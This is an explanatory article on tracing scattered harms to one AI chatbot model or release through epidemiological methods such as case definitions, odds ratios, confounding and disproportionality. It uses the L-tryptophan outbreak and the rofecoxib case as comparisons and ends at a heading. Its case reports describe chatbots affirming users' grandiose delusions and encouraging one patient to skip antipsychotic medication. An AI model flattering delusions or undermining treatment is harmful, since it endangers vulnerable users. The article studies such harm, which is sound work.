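# Tracing Scattered Harms to One AI Model: Epidemiological Methods and Cases

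## What has to be shown to blame one model

Epidemiology is the study of how often illness and injury occur in populations, and why. Much of the work is finding out whether people who fell ill in different places share a cause, such as a contaminated food or one manufacturer's drug. Artificial intelligence has created a new form of this problem. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a company's servers and answers people in many countries at once, so a fault in its model (the trained program that writes the answers) could harm users who have nothing else in common and whose doctors have no contact with one another. To trace the harm back, an investigator has to show that something unusual is happening, that AI is causing it, and that the fault lies in one company's model, or one release of it, rather than in chatbots generally.

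Psychiatric clinics have faced this problem since 2025. A man in his thirties came to a London emergency department with grandiose beliefs. He had slept about five hours in six nights and had long conversations with ChatGPT-4o, which affirmed that he was having a spiritual awakening. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) judged that the psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol he had taken beforehand were the more likely cause. In West London, a 13-year-old girl became manic three months after she started messaging a chatbot, an exchange that grew to thousands of messages. Aquilina (2026), who believed this was the first report of its kind, does not name the product in *Digital Echo Chambers*. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) described a 19-year-old whose chatbot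 encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic medication. They identify the chatbot only as Noah, the name he used for it.

*AI Psychosis* (Chong, 2025) describes a patient in Singapore who thought, with a hint of pride, that he might be the country's first case of psychosis from ChatGPT. In a Nigerian clinic audit, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, three of 28 patients reported worse suicidal thoughts after chatbot exchanges that felt to them like rejection. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told *The New York Times* about their patients' chatbot use. One forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento counted two cases among about 30 people she had evaluated in a year.

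The cases seen at any one of these clinics have several possible explanations. One release of one model may be making ill people worse by flattering them, all chatbots may be doing this, or some people who were going to fall ill anyway may have happened to be talking to a chatbot the week before. The London patient put the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor. That may reflect a difference between the products, but he tried only one prompt, presumably in a fresh conversation, whereas his exchanges with ChatGPT had gone on for days.

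### Excess, causation and attribution

Establishing whether there is an excess of harm requires a case definition, a denominator and a baseline rate. The case definition is a set of written criteria for who counts as affected. For example, investigators must decide before they start counting whether the Nigerian patients belong with the London man. The denominator is the number of people in the population the cases came from, and the baseline rate is how often the outcome would occur without the suspected cause.

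Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients in behavioural health care at one Tennessee medical centre. They found 28 (0.013%) with "AI psychosis", an informal label they applied where chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms. The denominator is thousands of times larger than the Sacramento psychiatrist's 30 or so, but the count still does not show an excess. Because chatbot use is part of the case definition, a patient who never used a chatbot could not be a case, so there is no rate among non-users to compare with the 0.013%.

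An excess of illness among chatbot users does not show that the chatbot caused it, because the users may have something else in common. A chatbot can also cause illness in some people without moving the yearly total outside its normal range. To show causation, investigators have to compare exposed people with similar people who were not exposed, check that the exposure came before the illness, and rule out other explanations. In the London case, the drugs are an obvious alternative explanation, and a single case history cannot rule it out.

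Suppose they do all this and AI use turns out to be harmful. They still have not shown whose AI, because that depends on whom they compared with whom:

- A class effect is harm from chatbots in general. To find it, they compare users with non-users.
- A product effect belongs to one company's model. The comparison has to be with people who use other companies' models in similar ways.
- A version effect belongs to one release of a model. Investigators then need the same product's users before, during and after that release, along with records of which version wrote what.

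### A table with invented numbers

In a hypothetical town of 99,000 adults, 9,000 talk to chatbots for hours a day. Over one year, doctors diagnose a first psychotic episode in 54 of these heavy users and in 180 of the other 90,000 adults. Heavy chatbot use is the exposure, meaning contact with the suspected cause, and the psychotic episode is the outcome.

| | Episode | No episode | Total | Risk |
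|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 54 | 8,946 | 9,000 | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | 180 | 89,820 | 90,000 | 0.2% |

The relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, or 0.6% / 0.2% = 3. A value of 1 would mean no difference in risk. The odds ratio is the product of one diagonal of the table divided by the product of the other, or (54 × 89,820) / (8,946 × 180) = 3.01. The two are close because the outcome is rare. They differ slightly more, at 5.0 and 5.2, in the textbook chapter *Measures of Association*, where a more common, invented disease affects 5% of the exposed and 1% of the unexposed.

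The odds ratio is useful because investigators often do not know how large the population is. In a case-control study, they start with people who have the outcome, find comparable people who do not, and ask both groups about past exposure. Here they could take all 234 patients and 234 healthy residents. Among the patients, 54 are heavy users; among the healthy residents, there would be about 21. The odds ratio is then (54 × 213) / (21 × 180), or about 3.04, and calculating it does not require knowing the town's population. Investigators cannot calculate risks or relative risks with this design, because they chose the number of healthy people.

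So heavy users have three times the risk. We can then split the same people by whether they already had severe insomnia when the year began.

| | Heavy users: cases / people | Risk | Everyone else: cases / people | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe insomnia | 50 / 5,000 | 1% | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| No severe insomnia | 4 / 4,000 | 0.1% | 80 / 80,000 | 0.1% |
| All | 54 / 9,000 | 0.6% | 180 / 90,000 | 0.2% |

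Within each row, the chatbot makes no difference. The threefold risk arises only because sleepless people are more prone to psychosis and also more likely to be up at night using a chatbot. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both exposure and outcome and produces a misleading association between them.

Adjusting for insomnia is right only if the insomnia came before the chatbot use. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman treated in San Francisco who began using ChatGPT after a 36-hour sleep deficit, but Aquilina's young patient said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to her chatbot. If chatbots cause sleeplessness, it is one of the ways they do harm, and splitting the table by it would hide a real effect. Investigators need dates to tell which came first, and case reports do not always include them.

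Suppose instead that the threefold risk is real. Of the 9,000 heavy users, 6,000 use model A and 3,000 use model B. If 36 of the 54 cases used A and 18 used B, clinicians will hear A's name twice as often, but the risk is 0.6% in both groups, so the harm looks like a class effect. If 48 used A and 6 used B, the risk is 0.8% for A's users and 0.2% for B's, the same as in the rest of the town, which would point to A. Investigators would then look at when A's 48 cases occurred. At the baseline rate, they would expect about one a month. Nine cases in nine months and 39 in the three months when a particular release was live would be strong evidence against that release, particularly because few users choose when they get an update, so mostly the same people used the model before and after it.

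### Why AI is an awkward exposure

The textbook chapter includes a caution for cases where patients all name one restaurant: "Is the restaurant just a popular one"? The same question applies to ChatGPT, which had more than 1 billion active users in July 2026 by OpenAI's count, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If some illness strikes one person in 10,000 each year for reasons unrelated to AI, a billion users will produce 100,000 cases a year, about 270 a day, and many of those people will have a chat log from the week before they fell ill.

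Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily. Non-users are a poor comparison group because they are older on average. A table from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), shows that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. Psychotic illness tends to begin in early adulthood, so age alone could produce a table like the invented one.

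A product's popularity also makes it harder to tell whether harms are linked to that product in particular. About half of American adults use a chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, so close to nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues found it named in 15 of their 28 cases, which is no sign of over-representation. That count doesn't clear ChatGPT either if some of the other records left the product out. Similarly, 24 of the 28 interactions came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period makes up more than half of the study's span, and chatbot use was growing during it. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

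Many people use several models. In Pew's table, the shares of adults who use each chatbot (ChatGPT 44%, Google's Gemini 24%, Microsoft's Copilot 17%, and so on down to Character.ai at 3%) add up to 116%, an average of more than two chatbots per user. A patient who says "the chatbot" may therefore be remembering conversations with more than one.

Even a patient who uses only one product may not know which model they used, because the company can replace the model without changing the product's name or interface. The San Francisco patient's ChatGPT, for example, switched automatically from GPT-4o to GPT-5 between her two hospital stays. If investigators assign cases to the wrong version, the estimated risks of the two versions become more similar, which can hide a real difference between them.

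Output also depends on the user, so two people using the same version of a model on the same day can receive very different responses. Shah and Morrin had a long transcript in which ChatGPT told their patient to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but also told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". They found no request for that kind of support in the transcript, but he might have made one in another chat they couldn't access.

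### Ambient and personal exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to fit AI into epidemiology's existing tools. It borrows a distinction from air pollution research between the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air and the amount that a given resident breathes in. Personal AI exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom or relying on it for company. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and shared information, whether or not they choose it. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an algorithm decide their insurance claim or set their wait in an emergency department, so people who don't use AI can't be assumed to be unexposed. Unlike smog, ambient AI exposure is not tied to a place, since one model update can change it for millions of people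 wherever they live.

The usual causal reading of a two-by-two table assumes that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome, and that the exposure is the same for everyone who has it. Statisticians call these two conditions the stable unit treatment value assumption. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both.

The first failure is interference. One person's activity changes what a recommendation algorithm shows to their friends, so that person's personal exposure becomes ambient exposure for others. Suppose that in the invented town, chatbot-written material spread among non-users and raised their risk from 0.2% to 0.3%. The relative risk for heavy users would drop from 3 to 2, so AI would look safer even though it had caused 90 more cases.

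The second failure is multiple versions of treatment. Because a chatbot adapts to each user, "daily use" describes thousands of different treatments. The 0.6% rate among heavy users could mean that every heavy user's risk had tripled. It could equally mean that nine in ten had the ordinary 0.2% risk, while the conversations of the remaining tenth had raised theirs to 4.2%. A company would need very different remedies in the two cases, and the table is consistent with both.

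Parikh and colleagues use the framework to sketch a study that someone could run, of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression. Researchers would measure chatbot use over 12 months, through questionnaires and app logs, and count new depressive episodes, adjusting for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, that chatbot time displaces other activities, and that the chatbot changes between measurements. As sketched, the study could also show only a class effect, because it measures exposure to chatbots in general. The framework does include which systems a person uses and how often a model is updated. Parikh and colleagues also treat a platform's change to its safety filters as a natural experiment, a shift in exposure that researchers did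 not arrange but can learn from. Studying such changes is the more promising way to trace harm to a single version.

Data that link exposure to outcome are missing. Platform logs cover only active users, and the companies control access to them. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking using data only from people who buy cigarettes. Representative surveys supply the denominator, but Parikh and colleagues know of none that links AI use to health.

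They caution that the pollution analogy has limits. Dirty air only harms, whereas AI may help, harm or do both, and they worry that the comparison could make ordinary use look like a disease. The line between ambient and personal exposure is also blurry, because someone scrolling through health posts picked by an algorithm chooses to scroll but doesn't choose the posts. More exposure also doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since moderate use might be good for people and extreme use bad. In that case, a simple comparison of users with non-users could average the two effects into a relative risk near 1 and miss both.

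## One maker's tryptophan: how an outbreak was traced to a single producer

In 1989 and 1990, investigators traced an outbreak of illness to a single maker of L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement. L-tryptophan is an amino acid found in meat, cheese and milk, and many Americans also took it in pills for insomnia, depression or premenstrual syndrome. In the autumn of 1989, three people in New Mexico who took the pills developed severe muscle pain, and blood tests showed very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Four physicians linked the illness to the pills within days, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Two of them had been medical school classmates and another was consulting on two of the three cases, which must have made it easier to compare notes.

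The illness became known as eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome (myalgia is muscle pain). US authorities received reports of more than 1,500 cases, including at least 37 deaths, according to the UK Committee on Toxicity's *COT Statement on Tryptophan and the Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome* (2004). Investigators traced it to tryptophan pills, then to one manufacturer, Showa Denko of Japan, and then to batches the company made after changing its production process. They never proved which chemical in those batches was responsible.

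### Linking the illness to tryptophan

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now uses the outbreak as a training exercise. CDC's *Investigating an Outbreak* lists 13 steps. The central ones are to write a case definition, search for cases systematically, describe them by time, place and person, form a hypothesis, and test it by comparing groups of people. CDC warns that the case definition must leave out the suspected exposure, but the definition behind the Tennessee count of "AI psychosis" included it.

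The New Mexico investigators left tryptophan out of their case definition, which required an eosinophil count of at least 2,000 per cubic millimetre, incapacitating muscle pain, and no other known explanation. *L-tryptophan and eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome in New Mexico* (1990) describes how they found cases by going through white-cell counts from May to October 1989 at nine laboratories. A patient could therefore enter the study even if no doctor had suspected tryptophan.

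The eosinophil threshold investigators choose affects who counts as a case. CDC soon adopted 1,000 nationwide. One patient in its training exercise, who had disabling pain and a count of 1,670, is a case at that threshold but not at 2,000. The US Food and Drug Administration's *"Dear Colleague" letter regarding the Research on Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome* (1992) cited a CDC estimate that another 3,000 tryptophan users had compatible symptoms but did not meet even the looser definition.

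The New Mexico team interviewed 11 patients and 22 controls, matched by age, sex and neighbourhood. All 11 patients had used tryptophan, compared with two of the controls. The two groups didn't differ significantly on 32 other possible risk factors, including vitamins, raw foods, medicines and water sources. CDC's *Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome and L-Tryptophan-Containing Products* (1989) reports a similar study in Minnesota, where all 12 patients had used tryptophan in the month before they fell ill and none of the 12 controls had used it in a similar period. An odds ratio can't be calculated for either study, because the formula divides by the number of patients who didn't take tryptophan, which was zero.

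*Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990) reports that rates were highest in the western states and that 68% of the patients were non-Hispanic white women aged 35 or over. Part of that pattern probably reflects who took tryptophan, since a survey in Minneapolis-St. Paul found that women used it more than men did. The timing was more informative, because 58 of the 64 patients in an early CDC series had fallen ill in or after July 1989, though Americans had been taking tryptophan for years. That suggested the product had changed, and investigators suspected a contaminant from the start, according to *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (Auerbach and Falk, 1991).

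The FDA warned the public on 11 November 1989 and announced six days later that it would seek a nationwide recall. Auerbach and Falk, of CDC, counted only eight reported cases that began after January 1990, and the most recent patients had kept taking tryptophan until they fell ill. Publicity usually increases reporting, so a sharp fall after the warning is good evidence that the pills were responsible. But the recall covered every manufacturer's tryptophan, so cases would have fallen in the same way whether the fault lay in tryptophan itself or in one company's product.

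### Comparing users with users

Six Japanese companies made the tryptophan sold in the United States. Other firms turned it into tablets and sold it under many brand names. To find out which company had made a patient's tryptophan, investigators had to work back from the retail brand to the tablet maker and then to the bulk producer, a process called traceback.

Investigators also needed different controls, people who took tryptophan and stayed well. None of the healthy people in the first Minnesota study took tryptophan, so compared with them, any manufacturer would have appeared to be at fault if even one patient had taken its product. The purchases of healthy tryptophan users show roughly what share of patients would have taken each manufacturer's product if all the products were equally safe.

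CDC's 1989 report describes two early attempts to trace the source. In Minnesota, 20 of 30 patients had used brands from one tablet maker, compared with 8 of 36 healthy users who had responded to a public appeal (odds ratio 7.0). People who answer an appeal may differ from other users, so Oregon's investigators recruited two control groups, one from volunteers and one from a random telephone survey. In Oregon, 14 of 29 patients had taken pills from a single lot of 4,500 bottles, compared with 2 of 24 volunteers (odds ratio 10.3) and 2 of 32 people from the survey (odds ratio 14.0).

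The best-known result came from Minnesota in August 1990, when Belongia, Hedberg and colleagues traced the tryptophan taken by 30 patients and 35 controls to its bulk producer (*An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome associated with tryptophan*).

| | Showa Denko | Another manufacturer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Healthy tryptophan users | 21 | 14 | 35 |

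Showa Denko had made the tryptophan used by 21 of the 35 controls (60%). If the manufacturer had made no difference, about 18 of the 30 patients would also have used its product, but 29 had. The odds ratio is (29 × 14) / (1 × 21), or 19.3.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.5 to 844.9. The interval is wide because only one patient had used another company's product. The odds ratio would have been 9.3 with two such patients and infinite with none. So the study is strong evidence that Showa Denko's tryptophan was more dangerous than its competitors', but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

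Results were similar in other states. In Oregon, 98% of 58 patients had used one manufacturer's tryptophan, according to a summary by NEJM Journal Watch (1990). In New York, *Risk factors for developing eosinophilia myalgia syndrome among L-tryptophan users* (1993) traced the tryptophan to Showa Denko for all 113 patients with a known source, compared with 69 of 95 controls.

A few patients seemed to be exceptions. In a study that the Committee on Toxicity reviewed, one patient had apparently taken another company's tryptophan. Investigators analysed it and found that its chemical profile exactly matched Showa Denko's product, not the other company's. They suggested that someone had mislabelled it during tableting or distribution. Investigators here used chemical analysis to correct the record of a product's source, much as they can use genetic matching of bacteria in food poisoning outbreaks.

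It helped that customers chose tryptophan by retail brand, and few can have known or cared who made the powder. People who take pills for insomnia may differ from people who don't in many ways that affect their health, but it is harder to see why the more vulnerable ones would have preferred one manufacturer's powder. CDC did consider in 1989 that users of particular brands might respond differently to tryptophan.

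### Batches made after the process changed

Showa Denko made tryptophan by fermentation with a bacterium. According to the Committee on Toxicity, the company switched to a new strain, Strain V, on 25 December 1988. It also cut the powdered carbon used for purification from 20 kg or more per batch in 1988 to 10 kg in most batches in 1989. Between October 1988 and June 1989, some batches partly bypassed a filter that removed large molecules.

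Belongia and colleagues compared retail lots of tryptophan that patients had taken with lots that healthy users had taken. They analyzed samples by liquid chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a mixture and shows each as a peak on a chart. One peak, called peak E, appeared in 9 of the 12 lots taken by patients and 3 of the 11 taken by healthy users.

| Feature of the lot | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
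|---|---|---|
| Less carbon in purification | 9.0 | 1.1 to 84.6 |
| Strain V | 6.0 | 0.8 to 51.8 |
| Peak E | 8.0 | 0.9 to 76.6 |

Two of these intervals include 1, the value for no difference, so the individual results are uncertain. The New York study had more people and examined a simpler question, when the product was made. Among users of Showa Denko's tryptophan, the odds ratio for product made after 1 December 1988 was 25.8, with an interval from 7.1 to 101.4. The equivalent in a chatbot is a version effect.

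It is much less clear which production change caused the harm. Batches made with Strain V also tended to be purified with less carbon (correlation 0.78), so comparing lots can hardly separate the effects of the two changes. Auerbach and Falk therefore considered the responsible change uncertain. They also noted that some tryptophan users fell ill before the changes, which suggests that the contaminant could be present under the old process too, at lower levels or less often.

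### The contaminant nobody identified

*Contaminants in L-tryptophan associated with eosinophilia myalgia syndrome* (1993) reports more than 60 minor contaminants in Showa Denko's tryptophan, six of them associated with the illness. The analysts worked on coded samples, so they could not know which had come from patients. Still, 60 comparisons at the conventional 5% threshold would produce about three associations by chance.

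Most attention went to EBT, the compound behind peak E. Philen, Hill and colleagues (1993), in *Tryptophan Contaminants Associated with Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome*, measured it in 101 lots. Both EBT levels and the number of lots used by patients changed over time, so the researchers compared lots made at around the same time. This comparison gave an odds ratio of only 1.56, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 3.23. EBT might be the cause, or it might only be a marker for the months when something else went wrong.

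Animal experiments did not resolve this. The Committee on Toxicity noted that EBT reproduced the inflammation around the muscles in rats but not the high eosinophil counts, and that rats fed tryptophan without EBT showed a milder thickening of the same tissue. *Structure determination of disease associated peak AAA from l-Tryptophan* (2018) identified the last of the six suspect contaminants as two closely related compounds, formed when tryptophan combines with fatty acids. *Peak AAA fatty acid homolog contaminants present in the dietary supplement l-Tryptophan* (2018) identified eight more compounds of the same family and traced the fatty acids to the bacterium's cell membrane, but knowing the compounds' structures doesn't show that they make people ill.

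Regulators drew different conclusions from this evidence. In 2001 the FDA still could not determine whether the cause was tryptophan, an impurity or some combination with other factors. It pointed to cases that occurred before and after the epidemic. *L-tryptophan-associated eosinophilic fasciitis prior to the 1989 eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome outbreak* (1992) covered 45 people with a related disorder, all diagnosed before 1988. Nine recalled taking tryptophan before they fell ill, compared with none of 126 patients with a different muscle disease.

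The UK committee thought a contaminant was a more likely cause than tryptophan itself. Some of its evidence came from Optimax, a prescription version with strict purity limits. Since 1994, more than 5,000 patients had taken Optimax with no confirmed case of the syndrome. By one estimate the committee cites, about 10% of people who took the implicated Showa Denko product developed it. At that rate, 5,000 patients would have produced about 500 cases. The lack of confirmed cases is hard to reconcile with tryptophan itself being the main cause, though a much smaller risk could have gone unnoticed.

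### Publicity, memory and the critics

Some epidemiologists rejected the whole chain of inference. Daniels, Hudson and Horwitz (1995) argued that the link to tryptophan rested on two small studies in which the patients and controls came from different sources and were subject to different exclusion criteria. This could have led to selection bias, where the way people enter a study creates an association that doesn't exist in the population. They also argued that patients and controls may have given answers of different quality, which is a form of information bias. They found that the studies linking the outbreak to one manufacturer could be biased in similar ways, and concluded that the cause remained unknown.

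Publicity could have contributed to both biases. The *Albuquerque Journal* began a series on tryptophan on 7 November 1989, according to the journalists' association IRE, and the Pulitzer Prizes credit Tamar Stieber's reporting with leading to the national recall. A doctor who had read the coverage might have ordered a blood count for an aching patient who took tryptophan but not for one who didn't. A patient who had read it might have tried harder than a healthy neighbour to remember taking tryptophan or to find a bottle at home.

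The New Mexico team used blood counts from before the newspaper series began, so the series can't have determined who got tested. It could have affected what people recalled in interviews, which is a reasonable worry about the link to tryptophan. But all 11 patients reported taking tryptophan, compared with 2 of the 22 controls. For memory alone to produce that difference, most of the controls would have had to forget pills they had taken, or most of the patients would have had to imagine taking them.

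Biased memory is an even weaker explanation for the link to Showa Denko. Patients' errors would have had to favour brands that happened to contain that one company's powder. Uneven traceback is a more serious possibility, because the tables leave out anyone whose source the investigators couldn't establish, and the investigators may have tried harder to trace patients' bottles than controls'.

The 1996 reply *Tryptophan produced by Showa Denko and epidemic eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* argues that no known bias or confounder explains the association, that several independent studies agreed, and that cases fell abruptly after the recall. It also cites a rise in risk with dose, which the New York study found, although the Committee on Toxicity refers to national surveillance that found no such relationship. The committee did not entirely rule out that growing use of tryptophan, together with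 doctors' new awareness of the syndrome, had created the appearance of an epidemic. That could explain a rise in reported cases among tryptophan users generally, but not why so few of the patients had taken tryptophan from the other five manufacturers. On balance, the attribution to Showa Denko looks sound, and it did not depend on identifying the chemical responsible.

### The same study with chatbot users

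Suppose investigators suspect that one chatbot model is causing first psychotic episodes. They could identify every first episode at a group of hospitals, using diagnostic criteria that don't mention AI, and include only the patients who had used any chatbot in the month before their symptoms began. The controls would be chatbot users without psychosis, found through a random survey of the same area.

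Each control would need the same reference date as their matched patient, because someone asked about a different month may have used a different version. The exposure would be the model each person used in the month before that date, ideally taken from account records. Matching on age and sex is straightforward, but matching on hours of use could hide some of the harm if the suspect model leads people to talk to it for longer. Matching on hours of use before the model's release would be safer.

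How many people would this take? Suppose 65% of controls used the suspect model and the true odds ratio is 2. The odds among controls are 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86, so the odds among patients are 3.71, which means that 78.8% of them used it. Investigators usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. These choices correspond to the constants 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

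n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.788 × 0.212 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.788 − 0.65)² ≈ 163

A slightly more exact version gives 166, so the study needs about 165 patients and 165 controls. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Controls who used the suspect model | True odds ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19.3 (as in Minnesota) | 16 |
| 65% | 2 | 165 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 450 |
| 90% | 2 | 490 |
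| 65%, with one person in five assigned to the wrong model | 2 | 530 |
| 65% | 1.1 | 7,700 |

Minnesota's 30 patients were enough because the effect was so large. Harm from a very popular model is harder to trace, as the 90% row shows, because there are few non-users to compare with its users. Roughly nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT. If errors in the records lead investigators to assign a fifth of each group to the wrong model, a true odds ratio of 2 shrinks to about 1.4, and they need three times as many people to detect it.

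The last row may be the most realistic. Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome was so rare without tryptophan that nearly every patient in 1989 had taken it. But psychosis was common long before chatbots, so a model could cause many episodes while raising the total among its users by only a tenth.

Investigators tracing harm to an AI model lack some of the advantages that the tryptophan investigators had. Pills came from numbered lots, and investigators could analyse what was left in the bottle. A saved conversation may not show which version of the model produced it, the company may not have kept that information, and it may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone wants to test it. Tryptophan users also didn't choose their bulk manufacturer, whereas chatbot users know whose product they are using. If lonely people prefer a particular companion app, its users may have more psychiatric problems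 for reasons unrelated to the model. Many people also use several chatbots. Chemists analysing tryptophan lots dealt with a similar problem by restricting some comparisons to people who had used only one brand, or even a single lot, but a chatbot study that did this would lose many participants.

Finding the effect of a particular chatbot version is harder still. Different lots of tryptophan were on sale at the same time, so two people who took the pills in the same week could have had different exposures. But if a company updates its chatbot for everyone overnight, a patient and a control who use it on the same date will have the same version, so comparing them can't show whether that version is harmful. Investigators could look for gradual rollouts, or for customers who had stayed on an older model. Otherwise they would have to compare the weeks before and after the update, and the update's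 effect would be hard to separate from that of anything else that changed in those weeks, just as the effect of Strain V was hard to separate from that of the missing carbon.

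## Rofecoxib: finding extra cases of a common illness

Three patients with a strange illness were enough to start the tryptophan investigation. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, harmed far more people, but mostly by causing heart attacks, which are common anyway. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States.

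An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra heart attacks. In the comparison groups of studies on similar painkillers, about 8 to 12 people in 1,000 had a heart attack each year. A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would therefore expect about one heart attack a year if the drug were harmless and two if it doubled the risk. But even if the drug were harmless, chance would produce two or more in about one year in four. And few people suspect a drug when an arthritis patient in their late sixties has a heart attack.

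Psychosis and suicide attempts also happen without chatbots, so looking for extra cases among chatbot users is more like investigating rofecoxib than investigating tryptophan.

### Reports without a denominator

Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because pre-approval trials can miss side effects. This monitoring, called pharmacovigilance, depends heavily on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The FDA typically receives about 6 million reports a year, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved its drug reports to AEMS, a new system that it says will show reports in real time. CIDRAP notes that it is unclear how the agency will judge the reports' credibility.

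People file a voluntary report only if they suspect the product, and they had little reason to suspect rofecoxib when someone had a heart attack. The reports also don't include the total number of users, so 60 reports of delusions linked to one chatbot could come from a user base of a thousand or a billion.

Analysts partly get around this by comparing reports with other reports. They look for disproportionality, an excess of one kind of report for one product. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Take these invented reports about two chatbots:

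| | Delusions | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 60 | b = 940 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot B | c = 10 | d = 490 | 500 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (60 / 1,000) / (10 / 500) = 6% / 2% = 3

So delusions make up three times as large a share of A's reports as of B's. A easily meets a common rule of thumb, which is that a combination is worth investigating if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that the difference isn't just chance.

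The ratio of 3 is not a relative risk, however. Suppose A has 30 million users and B has 5 million. Then each chatbot has two reports of delusions per million users, and the PRR is 3 only because B's users complain about everything else three times as often. Other changes that have nothing to do with harm can also move the ratio:

| What changes | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 1,000 | 10 of 500 | 3.0 |
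| A gains ten times as many users, who report at the same rates | 600 of 10,000 | 10 of 500 | 3.0 |
| News stories about A and delusions prompt 60 more reports | 120 of 1,060 | 10 of 500 | 5.7 |
| A billing dispute prompts 2,000 more reports about A | 60 of 3,000 | 10 of 500 | 1.0 |

The second row shows that popularity alone doesn't change the measure, which is its main strength. The last two rows are more worrying for chatbots, since the best-known products get most of the press coverage and their users have many other complaints. Popularity can still distort the measure if one product dominates the database. If 90% of all reports are about A and an analyst compares A with the whole database, including A's own reports, the PRR can never exceed 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, however dangerous A is.

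Reports work better when the illness is rare in the people affected. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) describes a statistical method for finding groups in which reports of harm are unusually concentrated. In a test on reports to the US vaccine database, the method quickly identified young men as the group at risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers already knew that young men were at risk, and health authorities had good counts of how many had received the vaccine. Someone applying the method to chatbots would need to know how many people in a group, such as teenage girls, use each model, and would have to make an assumption about how readily they report harm.

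### VIGOR: a fivefold difference from what?

The strongest evidence against rofecoxib came from trials and health records. The drug was promoted as easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory painkillers, which block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Rofecoxib belongs to a class that mainly blocks COX-2, the one more involved in inflammation. In the VIGOR trial, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or to naproxen, one of the older drugs. Their paper, *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, reports that ulcers, bleeding and similar problems occurred at about half the rate with rofecoxib as with naproxen over a median of nine months.

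Bombardier and colleagues also reported heart attacks in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. They presented this as a lower rate with naproxen (relative risk 0.2), but it could equally be described as a higher rate with rofecoxib. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful, all COX-2 drugs were harmful, or naproxen protected the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, a surprisingly large effect for a painkiller.

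The published count was also incomplete. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that had published VIGOR, reported that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Including them raised the rofecoxib count from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00 (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13).

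The three missing heart attacks mattered more to Bombardier and colleagues' claim that the difference was not significant among patients with no medical need for aspirin. That claim made the danger look confined to people who should have been taking aspirin. All three cases were in patients who didn't need it, and adding them raised the relative risk in that group from 2.25 to 3.00, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 12.78. Curfman and colleagues called the original contrast misleading. They had known about the extra heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but assumed the cases had come to light too late to include. A memorandum that emerged in litigation in 2005 showed that at least two of the paper's authors knew about them more than four months before publication.

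### APPROVe: a comparison with placebo

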